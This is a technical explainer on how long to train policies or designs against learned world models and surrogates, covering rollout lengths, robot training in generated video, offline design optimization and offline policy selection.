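- The networks use layer normalization, a rescaling of their internal signals that helps to keep errors from growing.

On 33 datasets, mostly from simulated control tasks, NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading cautious methods and achieved the best results to date on seven. Versions with short rollouts failed because they severely overestimated values. NEUBAY did best on data from poor policies and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage. Cautious methods have less to gain there because they stay close to behaviour that was not very good.

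The policy's tendency to try unfamiliar actions is a drawback in a real greenhouse. In a toy problem with two options and records of only one, NEUBAY's approach briefly tried the other and switched if its reward was higher, while a penalized policy always stayed with the familiar option. Such a trial does little harm in a toy problem, but an hour of experimenting with shut vents could ruin the crop.

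These results are consistent with Janner and colleagues' finding that 200-step rollouts were worse than short ones. MBPO ran every rollout to the full length, even when the networks' predictions disagreed, and switched networks at random on every step. Infoprop and NEUBAY each changed both practices. The evidence therefore favours a limit based on the model's accuracy along each rollout over any fixed number of steps, at least when the ensemble's predictions indicate where it is wrong.

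Engineers can also make the model better at long predictions. The usual way is to train it on its own multi-step predictions, but early in training these are mostly noise. In *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026) end each training rollout when disagreement among five prediction heads exceeds a threshold, so rollouts lengthen as the model improves. They set the threshold to the typical disagreement at the second predicted step after a warm-up period, and always simulate at least four steps. The table shows average prediction errors, in normalized units, for the four-legged robot ANYmal-D.

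| Training rollouts | Error over 32 steps | Error over 160 steps | Total rollout steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 32 steps | 0.314 | 0.429 | 3,250 |
| 8 steps after warm-up | 0.274 | 0.458 | 1,090 |
| Adaptive | 0.288 | 0.389 | 924 |

The adaptive method needed 72% fewer simulated steps than the 32-step method and was the most accurate over long predictions. Training on 8 steps gave the best short predictions and the worst long ones, so an engineer who compared models only over 32 steps would choose the wrong one for long rollouts. However, the test trajectories came from the same policies as the training data, and a newly optimized policy may take the robot to states where the model's errors are larger.

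## How long should a policy be trained in a learned world model before it is tried in reality?

Capping the length of simulated rollouts does not limit how long a policy trains on them. The greenhouse model's error about shut vents appears within a five-hour rollout, and each update on such rollouts can make the policy more likely to shut the vents. The policy may still open them on most hot afternoons after a few updates, but it probably won't after several thousand.

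MBPO (Janner et al.) typically makes 20,000 to 40,000 policy updates against each version of its model, but new real data can correct the model at the next refit. When real trials take weeks in a greenhouse, or need a person to reset objects for a robot, the engineer needs a rule for when to stop training in the model and try the policy in reality.

### A vote among models

An early rule for when to stop used a vote among several models. In *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018) trained a set of neural networks on the same real data, varying only the initial weights and the order of the data. They then trained the policy on rollouts generated by a randomly chosen network at each step.

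After every five gradient updates, the researchers ran the policy in each network separately and computed

share improved = (1/K) Σₖ 1[Ĵₖ(π_new) > Ĵₖ(π_old)],

where K is the number of networks, Ĵₖ is the return that network k predicts, and the bracket counts 1 if the policy has improved and 0 if it hasn't. Training continued while the share exceeded 70%. With five networks, at least four had to show an improvement. If the share fell below the threshold, the researchers allowed a few more updates in case it recovered. Then they paused training, collected new real data with the current policy, retrained all the networks and started again.

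One network's large error is less likely to mislead the vote than an average. Suppose some updates raise the predicted return by 40 euros in one network and lower it by 2 euros in each of the other four. The average rises by 6.4 euros, so a rule based on the average would continue training, but the vote would stop it. The vote also ends training fairly quickly when nothing is improving. If each of five comparisons were an independent coin toss, at least four would show an improvement 19% of the time, and this would happen at three checks in a row less than 1% of the time.

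Kurutach and colleagues found that a single model with held-out starting states was not enough, because the model tends to make the same mistakes wherever the rollout starts. An ensemble reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the vote, like the disagreement tests that end rollouts early, detects only errors on which the networks differ. If all five greenhouse networks wrongly predict that shut vents save fuel, the vote to continue will be unanimous, and more networks trained on the same records may well make the same prediction.

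In MuJoCo simulations, the full method matched model-free algorithms using about a hundredth as much real data, but this result doesn't isolate the vote's contribution. The vote was used only to decide when to pause training in the learned model. The full procedure ended when the policy performed well enough in the real environment.

### Robots that practise in generated video

Newer work applies the same idea to robots that see through cameras. The policy is usually a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into a short sequence of arm movements. The world model is a learned dynamics model that generates the video frames the cameras would show next. The policy responds to those frames, and this repeats until the attempt ends. A separate classifier labels the video as a success or failure. Training compares a group of attempts, typically eight, from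 the same starting image and makes the actions in the successful ones more likely.

*WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) improved a robot policy this way without letting it practise on the robot. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) added a return to real data partway through, and *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several cameras and longer tasks. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) focused on making the video model more accurate before policy training began.

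| System | Training in the model | New real data during training | Success on physical robots, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMPO | Until convergence, with no number given | None in the main tests | 53% to 70% |
| WoVR | 50 or 60 epochs on robot tasks | Once in simulator tests, never on robots | 51% to 80% on one robot, 16% to 29% on another |
| WoVR+ | 50 updates | None on robots | 39% to 56% |
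| GroundedDream | At least 50 rounds in simulator tests | None | 31% to 51% |

The training lengths are in different units, so 50 in one row isn't the same amount of optimization as 50 in another. Each WoVR+ update used 512 imagined attempts, so 50 updates used 25,600. The world model had learned the six robot tasks from 720 real attempts, so there were about 36 imagined attempts for each real one. None of the four teams used a vote like the one above, or a bound on the model's error, to set the training length.

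All four saw gains on physical robots, which is good evidence that training of this length can help, though some of the gains are more certain than others. WMPO succeeded in 21 of 30 trials, compared with 16 of 30 for its baseline, a difference of 17 percentage points with a standard error of about 12. GroundedDream succeeded in 102 of 200 trials, compared with 62 of 200 for its baseline, a difference of 20 points with a standard error of about 5.

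### What limits exploitation

The policy can exploit errors in either the video model or the classifier. A generated video may show the gripper lifting an object it would have missed in reality. The classifier can also label an attempt a success even when the video correctly shows it failing. When Liu and colleagues tested GroundedDream's classifier on accurate simulator video, it labelled 24 of 224 failed attempts as successes.

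Zhu and colleagues removed the KL penalty from WMPO to save memory and encourage new behaviour, and GroundedDream sets the penalty's weight to zero. But all four systems clip their updates. In GroundedDream, clipping removes the incentive to raise the probability of a sampled action by more than 20% in one round. This limits how fast the policy changes but not how much it can change in total, since fifty rounds at 20% each would multiply a probability by about 9,100.

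The main protection is therefore a world model that is more accurate in the states the policy visits. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the policy's own attempts, including the failures, because a model trained only on successful demonstrations can't simulate failure properly. Jiang and colleagues began some rollouts near the point where the starting policy usually fails, so that the model had less to predict. In their simulator tests, the average success rate was 82.5% with this change and 79.7% without it.

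WoVR+ also changes how the policy explores. Policies try new behaviour by adding random noise to their actions. Adding independent noise to each action in a sequence makes the arm jitter, which makes the world model's predictions worse. Zhou and colleagues instead added the same noise to every action in a sequence, which shifts the whole movement smoothly.

For GroundedDream, Liu and colleagues trained a second network, a critic, to distinguish generated videos from recordings of the same actions, and trained the world model to reduce the difference. They then trained policies in the corrected and uncorrected models, from the same starting policy and for the same number of rounds. On one task, placing a bowl on a plate, the starting policy succeeded in 74% of simulator tests. Over three training runs, the final policies averaged 77% with the uncorrected model and 97% with the corrected one.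 In one run, the uncorrected model produced no gain. No single training length is right for every model, and a policy that has stopped improving may benefit more from a better model than from further updates.

### When to go back for real data

The best evidence on timing comes from Jiang and colleagues, who used LIBERO, a simulator of robot tasks, in place of reality. They trained a world model on 1,500 attempts by the starting policy, improved the policy in that model, collected 1,000 more attempts with the improved policy, refined the model and resumed training. The table compares the results of this schedule with those of collecting all the attempts at the start, averaged over two sets of tasks.

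| Data for the world model | Final success |
|---|---|
| No training in a model | 50.0% |
| 1,500 attempts by the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 attempts by the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy, then 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5% |

An extra 1,000 attempts by the starting policy added 1.7 points, while the same number by the improved policy added 6.7. An engineer with a fixed budget of real trials should therefore save some until the policy has changed. The experiment doesn't show how many to save or when to use them, because it tested only one way of splitting the budget, with a single return to real trials.

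Jiang and colleagues also plotted success in the world model and success in LIBERO during training. Before the return to real data, success in the model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. Afterwards the two curves moved closer together. It makes sense to use some of the real trials when the gap widens, although a widening gap doesn't prove that true success is falling.

In WMPO, Zhu and colleagues tested a more regular schedule on a simulated block-stacking task. They collected 128 attempts, trained the policy in the world model, and used the new policy to collect the next 128. They report steady improvement, while DPO on the same schedule failed to improve from one batch to the next.

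For efficiency, Jiang and colleagues did not go back to their physical robots for more data after training the policy in the world model. Instead, they tried to cover more behaviour in advance by collecting data with policies from different stages of imitation training. On one robot, these policies came from six checkpoints between 25,000 and 50,000 steps. This gives the world model more varied actions to learn from, but none from a policy that has trained inside it. Liu and colleagues list the fixed world model as a limitation of GroundedDream because, as the policy changes, it may reach states that the model's training data don't cover.

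### Does success in the model track real success?

For WoVR+, Zhou and colleagues tested two policies on each of three tasks, with 120 attempts in the model and 120 on the robot for each policy and task. Success rates in the model and on the robot had a correlation of 0.97. This is limited evidence for a stopping rule, which has to rank checkpoints on the same task, because differences in difficulty between tasks could alone produce much of the correlation. The comparison also came before any training in the model, so the policies had not yet been able to exploit it. When rollouts began at the start of a four-stage phone-packing task, the model increasingly overestimated completion of the later stages.

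Liu and colleagues compared many policy checkpoints and found that two less accurate world models overrated weak policies most. This shrinks the differences in success rate that a stopping rule needs to detect. If a policy's true success rate fell from 80% to 60%, the drop would look smaller in the model and might be indistinguishable from noise.

The errors can be much larger in unfamiliar situations. Liu and colleagues moved a bowl outside the range of positions in the model's training data and ran a fixed policy 25 times. The policy never succeeded in the simulator, but the uncorrected model predicted success in 36% of attempts and the corrected model in 4%. Training a policy in the uncorrected model with the bowl in such positions would reward attempts that fail in the simulator.

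They also checked the rewards during training. At rounds 0, 25 and 50, they recorded a policy's actions in the model, replayed them in the simulator from the same initial state, and compared the outcomes using macro-F1, an accuracy score that gives successes and failures equal weight. For the corrected model, the score rose from 70% to 73% and then 86%. This is mildly encouraging, because growing exploitation should have lowered the score. But it counts both missed and false successes as errors, and only false successes are a sign of exploitation. The score also rose for the uncorrected model, from 63% to 80%, although the policy trained there ended with 72% success, against 88% for the policy trained in the corrected model.

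### What decided the stopping point?

Of the four papers, only the two on WoVR and WoVR+ track true success during training, both in a simulator. Zhou and colleagues tested their policies every ten updates on two tasks, adjusting a bottle and clicking a bell. The table shows success rates in percent from 256 random starting states.

| Updates | Bottle, same noise | Bottle, independent noise | Bell, same noise | Bell, independent noise |
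|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 72.7 | 72.7 |
| 10 | 77.0 | 65.6 | 81.3 | 75.8 |
| 20 | 80.9 | 77.3 | 86.7 | 68.4 |
| 30 | 86.3 | 78.5 | 86.3 | 74.2 |
| 40 | 88.3 | 68.4 | 89.5 | 74.6 |
| 50 | 91.8 | 74.2 | 93.8 | 86.3 |

With the same noise throughout each sequence, success was still rising when training ended at update 50, so a longer run might have done better. With independent noise, success on the bottle task fell by 10 points, about 2.6 standard errors, between updates 30 and 40. On the bell task, stopping at the first decline would have kept the checkpoint from update 10, with 75.8% success, and missed the one from update 50, with 86.3%.

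Zhou and colleagues report the policy from update 50 as their main result. It was also the best checkpoint on both tasks, so choosing the checkpoint by simulator success would have given the same policy. They used 50 updates on the physical robots too, without explaining the number. If they based that choice on the simulator results, they chose the robots' stopping point using true scores from other tasks.

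WoVR used real measurements for part of its early stopping. Jiang and colleagues tested imitation checkpoints on the physical robots and began training in the world model from the best one. If that checkpoint's reported success rate comes from the same trials, the optimizer's curse makes it a little too high, and the later gain is larger than it looks. Neither WoVR nor WMPO gives a rule for choosing the final policy. Liu and colleagues propose selecting checkpoints by their success in the world model, although a policy can also raise that score by exploiting the model's errors. In their repeated runs, they tested the final policy.

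None of the four papers plots success on a physical robot against training steps, which is understandable given how many trials that would take. WoVR+'s robot evaluation used 20 trials on each of six tasks. Running it at five checkpoints would take 600 trials, almost as many as the 720 used to train the world model, and the average success rate at each checkpoint would still have a standard error of about 4 or 5 percentage points.

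## How many gradient steps should be taken when designing against a learned score?

Sometimes the engineer is optimizing a single design, such as a molecule, an alloy or the shape of a robot's legs, instead of a policy. She has a table of designs that somebody has already made and measured, and she can't measure any new ones until her search is over. Researchers call this offline model-based optimization. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, review the field and describe its most common method. The engineer fits a neural network, the surrogate, to predict a design's score from the table. She then keeps the network fixed and changes the design, one small uphill step at a time:

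x_{t+1} = x_t + η∇f̂(x_t).

Here f̂ is the surrogate's prediction, ∇f̂ points in the direction that raises it fastest, and η sets the step size. After T steps she takes x_T as her design. As with a policy, she can use validation records to decide when to stop fitting the model, but not when to stop optimizing against it.

### A climb past the end of the data

Suppose the grower wants to know how strong to make the fertilizer. The records cover strengths x from 0 to 1 gram per litre, and the surrogate fits them perfectly with a profit of 6x − x² euros per square metre. Above 1 gram, salt damages the roots and lowers the real profit by 2(x − 1)² euros, which the records can't show. The engineer starts from the best recorded design, x = 1, with η = 0.01. (All the numbers are invented.)

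| Step | Strength | Surrogate score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 1.37 | 6.33 | 6.06 |
| 20 | 1.66 | 7.22 | 6.33 |
| 30 | 1.91 | 7.81 | 6.16 |
| 50 | 2.27 | 8.47 | 5.24 |
| 100 | 2.73 | 8.93 | 2.91 |
| 200 | 2.96 | 9.00 | 1.28 |

The true score peaks at step 20, and from step 55 the design is worse than the starting design. The surrogate score levels off only after about 100 steps, when most of the decline in the true score has already happened. With a step size of η = 0.005, the peak would come at about step 40, so a step count is of little use without the step size.

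### Two hundred steps for every task

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng et al., 2022) provides eight design problems that most later work uses. Most of its datasets leave out the highest-scoring designs, so that a method has room to improve on the data. In TF Bind 8, the goal is to find an eight-letter DNA sequence that binds strongly to a certain protein, and the dataset contains the lower-scoring half of the sequences. In Ant and D'Kitty, the design is the body of a simulated four-legged robot. A hidden scorer evaluates the resulting designs. It looks up real measurements for TF Bind 8 and runs a simulator for the robots. For superconducting materials, the scorer is a learned model, so its score is a gold score and could be wrong for unusual materials.

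Their plain gradient ascent started from the 128 best recorded designs and took 200 steps on every task. In the table below, 0 is the worst score in the full collection and 1 is the best. The last two columns show a more cautious method, which the next part explains.

| Task | Best recorded design | Plain ascent, best of 128 | Plain ascent, median | Cautious, best of 128 | Cautious, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
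| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.609 | 0.973 | 0.497 |
| TF Bind 10 | 0.467 | 0.657 | 0.474 | 0.730 | 0.465 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.518 | 0.476 | 0.439 | 0.386 |
| Ant | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.134 | 0.944 | 0.519 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.509 | 0.949 | 0.885 |

On TF Bind 8 and Superconductor, 200 steps improved even the median design beyond anything in the table. On Ant, they left the designs much worse than taking no steps would have. Papers usually report the best of 128 designs, which assumes that the engineer can test all 128. If she can build only one, the median is a better estimate of how it will perform.

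The benchmark's guidelines recommend a step size small enough that the predicted score rises with each step. Trabucco and colleagues gave no such advice on the number of steps. They used a fixed number and left an offline criterion for choosing it to future work.

### Training against the end of the climb

The cautious method in the table comes from an earlier paper by an overlapping team. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, changed the surrogate so that the number of steps would matter less. Their surrogate minimizes

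½·E[(f̂(x) − y)²] + α·(E[f̂(x₅₀)] − E[f̂(x)]),

where x is a recorded design, y is its measured score, and x₅₀ is the design that 50 ascent steps on the current surrogate reach from x. The first term fits the table. The second lowers the predictions where the climb ends and raises them at the recorded designs, so that the surrogate doesn't simply become pessimistic everywhere. The climb is repeated throughout training, so whenever the surrogate overrates some new region that 50 steps can reach, the loss lowers its score there too.

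Lowering the surrogate's score at the end of a search path should make later steps less harmful, because it flattens the slope leading there, and a flatter slope means shorter steps. The final search also takes 50 steps, which keeps it within the region where training has corrected the surrogate.

Training adjusts the weight α so that the average prediction at x₅₀ exceeds the average at the recorded designs by at most a margin τ. The margin is 0.5 standard deviations of the recorded scores for continuous designs and 2 for discrete ones. In the fertilizer example, with recorded strengths spread evenly from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.5 allows an average predicted gain of at most 0.7 euros. The original surrogate predicts an average gain of 5.5 euros from 50 steps, and the true gain would be 3.1. The method therefore suppresses real gains along with false ones, because it has no measurements at x₅₀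 to tell them apart.

The 2021 paper proves that, if α is large enough, the average prediction at x₅₀ is no higher than the average true score there. The proof rests on strong assumptions about how the network trains, and it doesn't show that x₅₀ is better than x. The experiments are more persuasive. When Trabucco and colleagues plotted the true score at every step, plain ascent did well at a hand-picked count and soon got worse, while the conservative surrogate's score stayed high. (One result is puzzling. A larger τ made the search more stable, although it loosens the constraint.)

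In the benchmark table, the conservative method prevented the failures on Ant and D'Kitty, but on Superconductor, where plain ascent was safe, it lost about two thirds of plain ascent's improvement over the best recorded design. Its average over seven tasks was 0.985, against 0.852 for the next best method, but much of that lead came from one task, Hopper Controller. *Offline Model-Based Optimization by Learning to Rank* (Tan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) later excluded this task because of a bug in the benchmark's code. Without it, the conservative method averages 0.81 and an older method, MINs, averages 0.80.

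### Where the later counts came from

Tan and colleagues took 200 steps with η = 0.001 on continuous tasks and 100 steps with η = 0.1 on discrete ones, using settings from two earlier papers. The discrete settings allow far more movement in fewer steps because the optimizer, Adam, rescales the gradient so that each variable moves by roughly η per step at most. Two hundred steps can therefore move a continuous variable by about 0.2 standard deviations, while 100 steps can move a discrete task's variables by about 10 units.

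Did researchers tune these counts with the benchmark's true scores? Design-Bench forbids this, and neither the conservative method nor the ranking method reports a separate search over counts for each task. But the true scores did inform some of the choices around the count:

- The 2021 paper defends its 50 steps partly with plots of the true score, which an engineer on a new problem would not have.
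- The benchmark's own ascent baseline rescales designs and scores, and its developers found that leaving this out made the result on Hopper Controller 1.4 times worse.
- *ROOT* (2025), a method that learns to turn low-scoring designs into high-scoring ones, compared 25, 50, 75 and 100 gradient steps and kept 100 as the best balance of performance and computing time. These steps generate its training examples and are not the final search, but its developers still chose the count by results.

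Researchers have also reused the same few tasks for years, and a step count that failed badly on most of them would probably not have become standard. The usual step counts will therefore probably work less well on a new problem than in published results.

### Testing the surrogate on hidden high scorers

In *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models*, Beckham, Piché and colleagues (2022) trained on designs scoring below a threshold and validated on those above it. This split imitates the design task, where the model must handle designs better than those it was trained on. They checked the model periodically during training and saved the best version according to each of five validation metrics. Then they ranked the metrics by how well they correlated with the true score on four Design-Bench datasets. The aim is to find a good metric on problems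 where true scores are easy to obtain, and then use it on problems where they are not.

This gives an offline rule for how long to train a model that generates designs, but not for how many ascent steps to take. It also removes the best designs, which are closest to where the search will go, from the training data. It tests extrapolation only within the range of designs in the table. If the greenhouse engineer hid all strengths above 0.8, a surrogate fitted to the rest could predict the hidden strengths perfectly and still be badly wrong at 2 grams.

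Tan and colleagues asked which measure of a surrogate's quality predicts the quality of the final design. They trained five kinds of surrogate with eight random seeds each and tested them on high-scoring designs that the benchmark hides. They compared squared error with a ranking measure. To compute the ranking measure, they took the share of the surrogate's top k designs that were truly in the top k, then averaged this share over all k. The table shows how each measure correlated with the true score of the final design. A positive figure means surrogates that did better on the measure tended to produce better designs.

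| Task | Squared error | Ranking measure |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| D'Kitty | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Superconductor | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| TF Bind 8 | −0.24 | 0.52 |
| TF Bind 10 | −0.57 | −0.09 |

Ranking was the better guide on every task, but it was useful on only two or three. It also can't be used to choose a step count, because a surrogate's ranking score is the same whether the engineer takes 10 steps or 200.

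Tan and colleagues then trained surrogates to put designs in the right order instead of predicting their scores. If a surrogate ordered all possible designs correctly, its highest point would be the true best design, and the engineer could climb until the search converged. With the fixed step counts above, their two versions had average ranks of 2.2 and 2.7 among 22 methods, and the next best had 5.9. It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the ranking loss. Adding only that loss to plain gradient ascent raised the Ant score from 0.273 to 0.280, while the full method, which also groups the training data differently and rescales the surrogate's output, reached 0.949.

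A ranking surrogate doesn't estimate what a design is worth, so the engineer can't weigh its prediction against the cost of building the design. Optimization can also overshoot even when the surrogate ranks every design in the table correctly. The fertilizer surrogate orders every recorded strength correctly, but gradient ascent on it still ends at 1.28 euros.

### Learning the size of each step

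Perhaps the search could learn when to take smaller steps. *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Policy-Guided Gradient Search* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed step size η with a policy that takes the current design as input and outputs a separate multiplier for each design variable. A multiplier can be negative, so the policy can move a variable against the surrogate's gradient.

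The training data come entirely from the table. The researchers built random sequences of 50 high-scoring designs from it and calculated the multipliers that would have moved the search from each design to the next. The reward was the change in measured score. They then trained the policy with a cautious method that gives low values to actions missing from the data.

The learned steps shrank as the search went on, but not enough to act as a stopping rule. The search still ran for a fixed 50 steps, and some scores fell when it ran longer.

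| Steps | Ant | D'Kitty | Superconductor | TF Bind 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.98 |
| 70 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.88 |

Chemingui and colleagues attribute the declines to the training sequences, which all had 50 designs. The policy had no practice with longer searches.

At 50 steps, the method beat the published results for plain ascent on all four of these tasks. It did much worse in the later comparison by Tan and colleagues, scoring 0.715 on Ant and 0.444 on Superconductor. Its average rank there was 13.2 out of 22, behind plain ascent at 11.6, though it still clearly beat plain ascent on both robot tasks.

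Chemingui and colleagues also built an offline test for choosing other settings. It places a proposed design in a learned map of designs, finds the ten nearest recorded designs and averages their measured scores. They used it to choose how much of the table to use and how long to train the policy, from 32 combinations of the two, and the chosen training lengths ranged from 50 to 300 epochs. They did not use it to choose the number of search steps, and it would probably be a poor guide to that, because an average of recorded scores can never exceed the best recorded score. In the fertilizer example, if the test measured distance by strength alone, the ten nearest records would be the same at every step, so it would give steps 20 and 200 the same score.

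### Does any offline rule beat a fixed count?

None of these papers shows an offline rule for choosing the number of steps that beats a fixed count. The review by Kim and colleagues treats the number of steps, T, as given, and its main proposals for future research don't include a rule for choosing it.

Work from 2026 has focused on what the surrogate should learn. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) argues that a method should preserve the information it needs along its search path instead of approximating the score everywhere. Its method builds artificial search paths from the offline dataset, trains a model on them and uses the model to generate designs. This may make a given number of steps safer, but it doesn't determine when to stop.

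No test based only on the records can find the best step in every greenhouse. Suppose that strong fertilizer does no harm in a second greenhouse, so the surrogate is right everywhere. The two greenhouses have identical records, so any such test must give the same step for both. If that is step 20, the second grower gets 7.22 euros when 9.00 was available. If it is step 200, the first grower gets 1.28 when 6.33 was available. Choosing correctly between the two steps requires knowledge from outside the table, such as what salt does to roots.

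Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, make a related point formally. They bound the chance that a surrogate ranks a nearly optimal design below a clearly worse one. One term in the bound measures the mismatch between the recorded designs and the ones that matter for the search, and more records of the same kind don't reduce it. If the best designs lie too far from the data, they conclude, no offline method can avoid over-optimistic extrapolation. (They also conclude that ranking has better guarantees than regression, but their bound for regression leaves out the mismatch term, so the comparison is uneven.)

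An engineer who can test a batch of designs at the end does not have to choose a single number of steps. The standard protocol tests 128 designs, usually all taken after the same number of steps. She could instead save designs from several points along each path and divide the tests among them. In the fertilizer example, four tests at steps 10, 20, 50 and 200 would find the design worth 6.33 euros, while four tests at step 200 would find nothing better than 1.28 euros.

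## Can the best checkpoint be chosen from logged data alone?

Even a small batch of real tests may not be feasible, for example when each one would put a crop or a patient at risk. Suppose the greenhouse engineer has ten saved policies and two years of records from the old controller, and must choose one policy to install without testing any of them. Researchers call this problem offline policy selection. The usual approach is to estimate each policy's return from the records, which is called off-policy evaluation, and install the policy with the highest estimate.

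Estimates of return don't have to be accurate to identify the best checkpoint, because an equal error on every candidate doesn't change the choice. Researchers therefore often judge a selection method by its regret, which is the true return of the best candidate minus that of the chosen one. They also use rank correlation, which is 1 when the estimates put the candidates in the right order and near 0 when the estimated order is unrelated to the true one.

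### Reweighting the records

Importance weighting counts each recorded episode according to how much likelier it would have been under the new policy. If b is the old controller, π the new policy and Gᵢ the return of episode i, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ, where wᵢ = Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ)/b(aₜ|sₜ).

The estimate is right on average, provided the old controller sometimes took every action that the new policy would take, but multiplying the hourly factors makes it unreliable over long episodes. Suppose the old controller chose between two heater settings with equal probability each hour, and the new policy picks the first setting 90% of the time. Each hour then multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2. Over a 24-hour episode the weights still average 1, but a day with twelve hours of each setting has a weight of about 0.000005, while a day spent entirely on the first setting has a weight of 1.3 million.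 The old controller produces such a day only once in 17 million, so two years of records will almost certainly contain none, and the estimate will usually be far too low.

A common rule of thumb estimates the effective sample size as the number of episodes divided by the average squared weight. In this example, the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.64 every hour and reaches about 143,000 after a day. The engineer would need almost 400 years of records to learn as much as she would from running the new policy for one day. With week-long episodes, she would need about 10³⁶ recorded weeks. Liu, Zhao and colleagues consider the method impractical for anything but short tasks (*Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation*, 2025).

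Newer methods weight each state-action pair by its frequency under the new policy divided by its frequency in the logged data. This avoids the long product of per-step ratios, but the engineer has to train another model to estimate the weights.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) learns a Q-function, Q(s, a), which predicts the return from taking action a in state s and following the new policy afterwards. It works as follows:

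1. Take a recorded state s, action a, reward r and next state s′.
2. Compute the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), using the action that the new policy would choose in s′.
3. Adjust the network so that Q(s, a) moves towards the target, and repeat over the whole log many times without changing the policy.
4. Average Q(s₀, π(s₀)) over the recorded starting states to get the estimated return.

FQE doesn't multiply weights together, and it can learn from single transitions. Its second step is less reliable when the new policy would choose an action that the log doesn't contain, such as shutting the vents in s′. The network then has to extrapolate the action's value, and the update passes this estimate back to earlier states. FQE can therefore be wrong in the same way as the dynamics model. The engineer must also choose the network's size, its learning rate and how long to train it.

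### Selection by Bellman error

A correct Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[Q(s′, π(s′))].

Many training methods produce a Q-function along with the policy, so an engineer could pick the checkpoint whose Q-function has the lowest Bellman error. This error is the average squared difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation.

However, the log shows only one next state for each recorded action, and the equation needs the average over all possible ones. The difference computed from a single next state is the temporal-difference (TD) error. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, write out what happens when it is squared:

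average squared TD error = Bellman error + average variance of r + γQ(s′, π(s′)).

The variance depends on the candidate, so it can change the choice. Suppose that tomorrow is equally likely to be cloudy or sunny, and that the crop will earn 80 euros if it is cloudy and 120 if it is sunny. The correct Q-function gives tonight a value of 100 and tomorrow a value of 80 or 120. Ignoring discounting, its TD error has a size of 20 tonight and zero tomorrow, so its average squared TD error is 200. A wrong Q-function that also values tonight at 100, but values a cloudy day at 90 and a sunny day at 110, has an error of size 10 both times. Its average squared TD error is only 100, so the engineer would choose it over the correct one.

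Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest Bellman error can fail even when the error is known exactly. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a Q-function that is 100 times the optimal one. It ranks every action correctly, so its greedy policy is optimal, but its Bellman error is huge. Selection by Bellman error would therefore favor a noisy copy of the optimal Q-function over it, however much data was available.

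A low Bellman error on the log does not prove that a checkpoint is good, because the log covers only some actions. Suppose a greenhouse log has no record of the vents being shut on a hot afternoon. A Q-function could overrate that action by 50 euros and carry the discounted overestimate back to every earlier state. The Bellman equation would then hold for every recorded transition, so the error on the log would be zero, even though the policy would shut the vents and damage the plants.

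### Ranking 256 policies per task

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested policy selection on ten simulated tasks, including standard control problems, moving blocks with a robot arm, and using camera images to steer a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom. For each task they trained 256 policies from logged data, varying network size, learning rate and training length. They then ran every policy for 100 episodes to find its true value.

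The policies came from three training methods. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions. Critic-regularized regression (CRR) also copies them, but gives more weight to those with high estimated value. D4PG maximizes its learned Q-function, with nothing to keep it near the recorded behaviour, so it is the most exposed to overoptimization.

The choice of estimator mattered a lot. The Q-functions left over from training overestimated the value of nearly every policy, especially those trained with D4PG. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG policies could appear to be the best when they were the worst. Fitting a new Q-function with FQE reduced the overestimation considerably. The rank correlation between FQE's estimates and true value was above 0.9 on most tasks for behaviour cloning and CRR, but it stayed low for D4PG on the humanoid tasks. Ranking policies by average TD error worked poorly.

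Paine and colleagues measured regret assuming that someone could test the five highest-ranked policies and keep the best. For behaviour cloning and CRR, this regret was often close to zero and usually much lower than the median policy's regret. For D4PG it was usually better than the median too, and FQE tended to do better than the training Q-function. These are good results, but an engineer who can't run any tests has to rely on the top-ranked policy. The ranking was also most reliable for policies that stayed close to the recorded behaviour, which are the least likely to have overoptimized.

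Some engineers still use the weaker estimator. For example, *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) trains policies to regulate the gaps between buses and follows this workflow, but it ranks the policies by their average Q-value from the last epoch of training.

### Tuning the evaluator

FQE has its own settings, and Paine and colleagues used defaults for them. They found that the number of FQE training steps made little difference in most cases, but left open how to choose the other settings. That choice is circular, because an engineer needs true returns to find which settings give accurate estimates, and if she had true returns she wouldn't need FQE.

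Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to break the circle with a method called BVFT (batch value-function tournament). It compares the candidate Q-functions in pairs:

1. For candidates Q₁ and Q₂, sort the recorded state-action pairs into groups within which both functions are nearly constant.
2. In each group, average the target r + γ maxₐ′ Q₁(s′, a′) over all the records.
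3. Measure how far Q₁ is from these averages.
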